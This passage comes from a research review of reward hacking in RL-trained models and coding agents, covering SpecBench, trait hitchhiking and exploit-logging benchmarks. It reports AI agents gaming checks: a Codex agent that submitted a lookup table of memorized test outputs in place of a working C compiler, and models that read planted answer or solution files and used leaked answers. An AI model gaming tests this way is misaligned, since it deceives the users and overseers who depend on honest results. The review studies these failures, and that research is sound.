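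The second figure varied greatly between runs, and the share ended below 12.8% in five of the ten. Tripling the learning rate made the effect much clearer. The share then rose by about 60 percentage points when all problems had the same wrong answer, and still fell by about 10 points when the wrong answers were all different. GRPO gave similar results, with a rise of 66 points and a fall of 10.

A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer with the same probability on all N problems, the checker accepts it on a fraction u of them, and the model's pass rate is V on every problem. Adding up the pushes from all the problems gives

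N × probability × (u − V)

If only one of the 64 problems accepts the answer, u is about 0.016, and the 63 rejections outweigh the one acceptance. If all the problems accept it, u is 1, and training reinforces the answer until the pass rate also reaches 1. An answer that half the problems accept can become more frequent at first, then less frequent once the pass rate exceeds 50%. In a real network, the result also depends on where the model already tends to give the wrong answer and on how strongly the prompts affect one another.

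To check whether sharing a network was the cause, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy. All the copies started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps. The number of problems that accepted the wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, the wrong answer's share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9%. This is an unusually clean test of the learner because the reward, problems and network design were also the same.

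It also nearly isolates the planner's contribution to the failure. If the objective includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a given problem by the same factor. The accepted wrong answer would keep its 12.8% share, so any change in that share would come from the planner. Sharing across prompts can therefore protect the designer from an exploit that works on few prompts and spread one that works on many.

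At the two highest learning rates for Adam, however, training amplified even the wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem. Adam is the standard method for calculating updates, and most of these runs used it. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Li, Pandey and Chen had trained it to give the wrong answers some of the time before reinforcement learning began. No one has tested the same prediction on a large language model.

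If it holds there, it affects which checker errors engineers should fix first. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from the checker. At the higher learning rate, removing the shared wrong answer led to accuracy 38 points higher than removing the scattered ones. At the lower rate, the difference was 8 points.

### Traits that spread without earning reward

Training can also spread a behaviour that never earns reward itself, if it tends to occur in outputs that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread by selection. For a single training step, the equation can be written as

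change in the trait's average = covariance between the trait and an output's growth

where an output's growth is its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose 20% of outputs end with a confident claim, and these earn a reward of 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.5. If a training step multiplies each output's probability by 1 + 0.1 × (reward − average reward), the share with confident claims rises from 20% to 20.16%. Repeated over many steps, this can make the trait common, although the reward function never checks for it.

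*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests this in a simulation that uses GRPO. The reward depends only on the quality of an action, not on whether the action displays the trait. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common, for the same reason that training cannot directly reinforce an exploit it never samples.

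Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

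*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This is likely because a trick for one environment is reinforced only there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced everywhere. The wrong answer accepted on all 64 multiplication problems had the same advantage over the answers accepted on only one.

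Variety is a property of the training data, so this prediction does not isolate the effect of the learning algorithm. A trait can also spread because it earns more reward or because the starting model's successful outputs already have it. To attribute the spread to the algorithm, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data with the same reward and change only the update rule.

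## Coding agents that pass the visible tests under different search strategies

Engineers often run a trained model inside an outer search algorithm. For example, a coding agent writes a program, a test suite scores it, and the search algorithm selects which version the agent works on next. Researchers can then change only the search algorithm and keep the model and tests fixed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared outer searches on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each cover a single feature. A hidden suite tests the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering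 the groups, while a hidden test can require all three in one query.

The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both suites. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The visible pass rate is the objective here, and the hidden pass rate stands in for the intended goal.

### Three outer searches

Each step of the outer search produces a complete new version of the program. The three searches differ in which version they build on and which they return:

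- AIDE is a tree search. It expands the version with the highest visible score, and the agent drafts a new approach, fixes a bug or improves what is there. It can keep several branches.
- Linear is a single chain. Each step refines the latest version, and the search returns the last one whatever its score. It follows the "Ralph" loop created by the programmer Geoffrey Huntley.
- Autoresearch is also a single chain, but it keeps track of the version with the best visible score and returns that one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy designed it, as Fortune (2026) reports, for one agent improving one piece of code along a single path.

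If the visible pass rates along a chain are 50%, 80% and then 70%, Linear returns the third version and Autoresearch returns the second.

Zhao and colleagues ran these searches with three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, so they differed on the hidden tests.

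| Agent | Result under the three searches |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gap of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three |
| Codex | Highest hidden pass rate with AIDE, largest gap with Autoresearch |
| OpenCode | Largest gap with AIDE, higher hidden pass rates with Autoresearch and Linear |

With Claude Code, the gap is not much smaller under Linear than under strategies that choose versions by their visible score, even though Linear never compares versions. This suggests that choosing by visible score is not the main cause of the gap. The gap probably persists because the agent runs the visible tests itself and edits its code until they pass, so each step contains its own search, which stays the same when the outer search changes.

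Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for Codex, keeping the best-scoring version can amplify over-optimization of the visible tests. That can't be a general rule, since OpenCode did better with Autoresearch than with AIDE. OpenCode ran different models from the other two agents, so either the models or the agent software could explain the reversal.

### More steps

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked the typical gap, averaged over the middle half of the runs, and the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The typical gap never reached zero for any agent, and for Codex and Claude Code it started smaller and rose late in the search. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often grew. The typical gap rose under AIDE and Linear and was flatter under Autoresearch.

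An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found a clearer trend. Agents optimized kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The objective was each kernel's speed in isolation, but the intended goal was to train a whole neural network faster. The gap between success on the objective and success on the real task grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

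The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates can grow even as the programs improve. If the visible pass rate rises from 60% to 100% while the hidden one rises from 50% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40, but the user has a better program. To know whether more search does harm, one has to look at the hidden pass rate by itself.

Longer reasoning inside the model has a similarly mixed effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared exploited their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation.

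Changing how the search works may help more than changing how long it runs. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite a search agent's code while the model inside the agent stayed the same. They then tested the agent on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training task that were not used in the rewriting. The original version produced reward hacking in 55% of them (21 cases), a version from midway through in 39%, and the final version in 32% (12 cases).

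The original agent always expanded its best-scoring program. The final one spread its effort over five styles of drafting, favouring those that had scored well or that it had rarely tried. But its prompts had changed too, and now included a statement that a private evaluation would follow. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell from the results which rewrites caused the fall. They can exclude one new rule, meant to avoid picking programs that had scored high by luck, because replaying the runs showed it never changed which program the agent picked.

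### A compiler that memorized its tests

One SpecBench task was to write a C compiler. In a run of Codex with AIDE, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table, and submitted a 2,900-line program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table instead for its higher visible score. The extra search lowered the hidden-test score by 43 points, so stopping early would have been better, as it was for the robot planners with faulty world models.

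*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. Its remedy is a separate agent that inspects each candidate that passes evaluation and bars any it flags as an exploit from becoming a parent. This changes the planner but not the scoring.

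The same problem appears when the search is over the software around an agent. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a variant that scored 100 on the 30 tasks used to select it, compared with 46.7 for the original, but the perfect score was an artifact.

Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. A more common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues write that this failure was not deliberate reward hacking, although it counts toward the gap between visible and hidden test scores in the same way.

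### How much of the gap is gaming?

Weaker models passed almost as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as more reward hacking, but the same pattern would appear if weaker models were simply worse at building large programs.

Tests that combine features are harder to pass, even for an honest programmer. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only about 77% (0.95⁵) of tests that combine five features. An 18-point gap between the two kinds of test can therefore appear without any gaming.

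Program size probably matters for the same reason. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Larger programs offer more chances to cheat, but they also have more parts that can fail to work together. The fit was loose, with an R² of 0.21.

A compiler can have a gap even if it was never optimized against the visible tests. One that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a different test suite, had a gap of 14.5 points on SpecBench. Nearly all of this gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, since the compiler's own test suite contained only valid programs. A small gap is not a sign of quality, since some compilers that didn't work at all had a gap of zero.

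A control for inability would run the same model twice, with the same search and the same number of steps. One run would see only single-feature tests, and the other would also see tests that combine features. A fresh suite that neither run had seen would then score both. Call the second run's score on it the reachable score, since it estimates what the model can build when the objective asks for it. With the first run's score on the fresh suite as the hidden score, its gap splits into

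visible − hidden = (visible − reachable) + (reachable − hidden)

If the first run passes 100% of its visible tests and 50% of the fresh suite, the gap is 50 points. If the second run passes 70% of the fresh suite, 30 of those points reflect the model's limits or harder tests, and the other 20 come from the first run's narrower objective. Some of those 20 points may not be gaming, because an agent can overlook combinations that nothing prompts it to check.

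Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible suite and kept the hidden suite unchanged. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests checked for it. That task has only 11 hidden tests, though, so each one is worth about 9 points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. A plausible explanation is that the agent lacked the ability to do these tasks.

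Telling a model not to cheat is another control, since it gives the model no new skill. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly ruled out the relevant exploit, exploitation fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Some exploitation remained, so comparing results with and without the instruction can't measure all of the gaming either.

### Harder tasks and harder exploits

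Researchers can avoid most of this problem by logging exploits directly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, and recorded whether they took shortcuts like using leaked answers or skipping required steps. Thaman scored the correctness of the final answer separately.

Each task had a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available. The hard version had two to ten times as much data, added distractions, and set tighter limits on time and memory. A successful honest run took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. These are the exploit rates for six of the models:

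| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be significant individually, so the evidence is that the rate rose consistently across models.

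In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of the exploit instead. Five models played the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a file system that contained the answer. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions gave the answer's location. At higher levels, the models had to look for it among more and more folders, and at the hardest level it was also encrypted.

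Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every game at the level where it was easiest to reach, and in none at any other level. The average rate for the other three models fell steadily as the answer became harder to reach. The easiest level is a doubtful baseline, because a model could take being told the answer's location as permission to look. In a separate experiment with Wordle and two other puzzles, Roth and colleagues made the games harder without changing the exploits. Exploit rates then rose for most models, as they did in Thaman's tasks.

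*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted solutions and test files in 89 coding and terminal tasks. Agents including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files more often on harder tasks. When given only a general warning against unintended shortcuts, Claude Opus 5 opened them at a rate of 17.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 15.9%.

### The easiest route or equal pay?

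One explanation for these results is that the planner picks whichever solution is easiest to find. Another is that the objective rewards an exploit as much as a legitimate solution, so the agent has no incentive to avoid exploits.

Suppose honest work succeeds with probability p and takes h steps, while the exploit succeeds with probability q and takes e steps. If success is worth 1 and the agent behaves as if each step cost c, it takes the exploit when

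q − c × e > p − c × h

Harder honest work raises h, and a harder exploit raises e, so effort alone could explain both sets of results. But an agent that only maximizes its score, with c = 0, could also switch to the exploit if a harder task lowers p, its chance of honest success. Thaman's hard versions probably changed both h and p, because they lengthened the work, tightened the limits and added hidden checks.

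The Wordle result is better evidence that reachability matters. The hidden answer was worth the same at each of the first five levels, and a planner that searched thoroughly would have found it every time. Two models stopped using it as soon as they had to look for it. Either they did not search or they no longer thought they had permission, and the size of the reward explains neither. In a related experiment with ten Wordle games in a row, models often took several games to discover the exploit but almost always kept using it afterward. Ease of discovery also matters in training, because training can reinforce only the exploits a model samples.

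In the terminal tasks, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of the run. This timing also suggests that agents don't turn to exploits only after honest work has failed.

In SpecBench, any program that passes all the visible tests is an exact optimum, whether it is the reference compiler or a complete table of answers, which is why the search can accept the easier route. The planner is responsible for the whole loss from the 2,900-line program if the reference compiler is taken as the exact optimum, but the objective is responsible if the complete table is. Ng's test favours blaming the search, because the reference compiler scores 100% and AIDE settled for 97%, but adding the missing answers to the table would also have scored 100%.

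Scoring programs on fresh tests would break this tie, since a table of old answers would earn nothing on them. But fresh tests alone would not enable an agent to build a compiler it otherwise couldn't. One could test whether effort matters separately from the chance of success by lengthening the honest work without making it less likely to succeed, while leaving the exploit and its reward unchanged. A rise in exploitation would then have to come from the planner.
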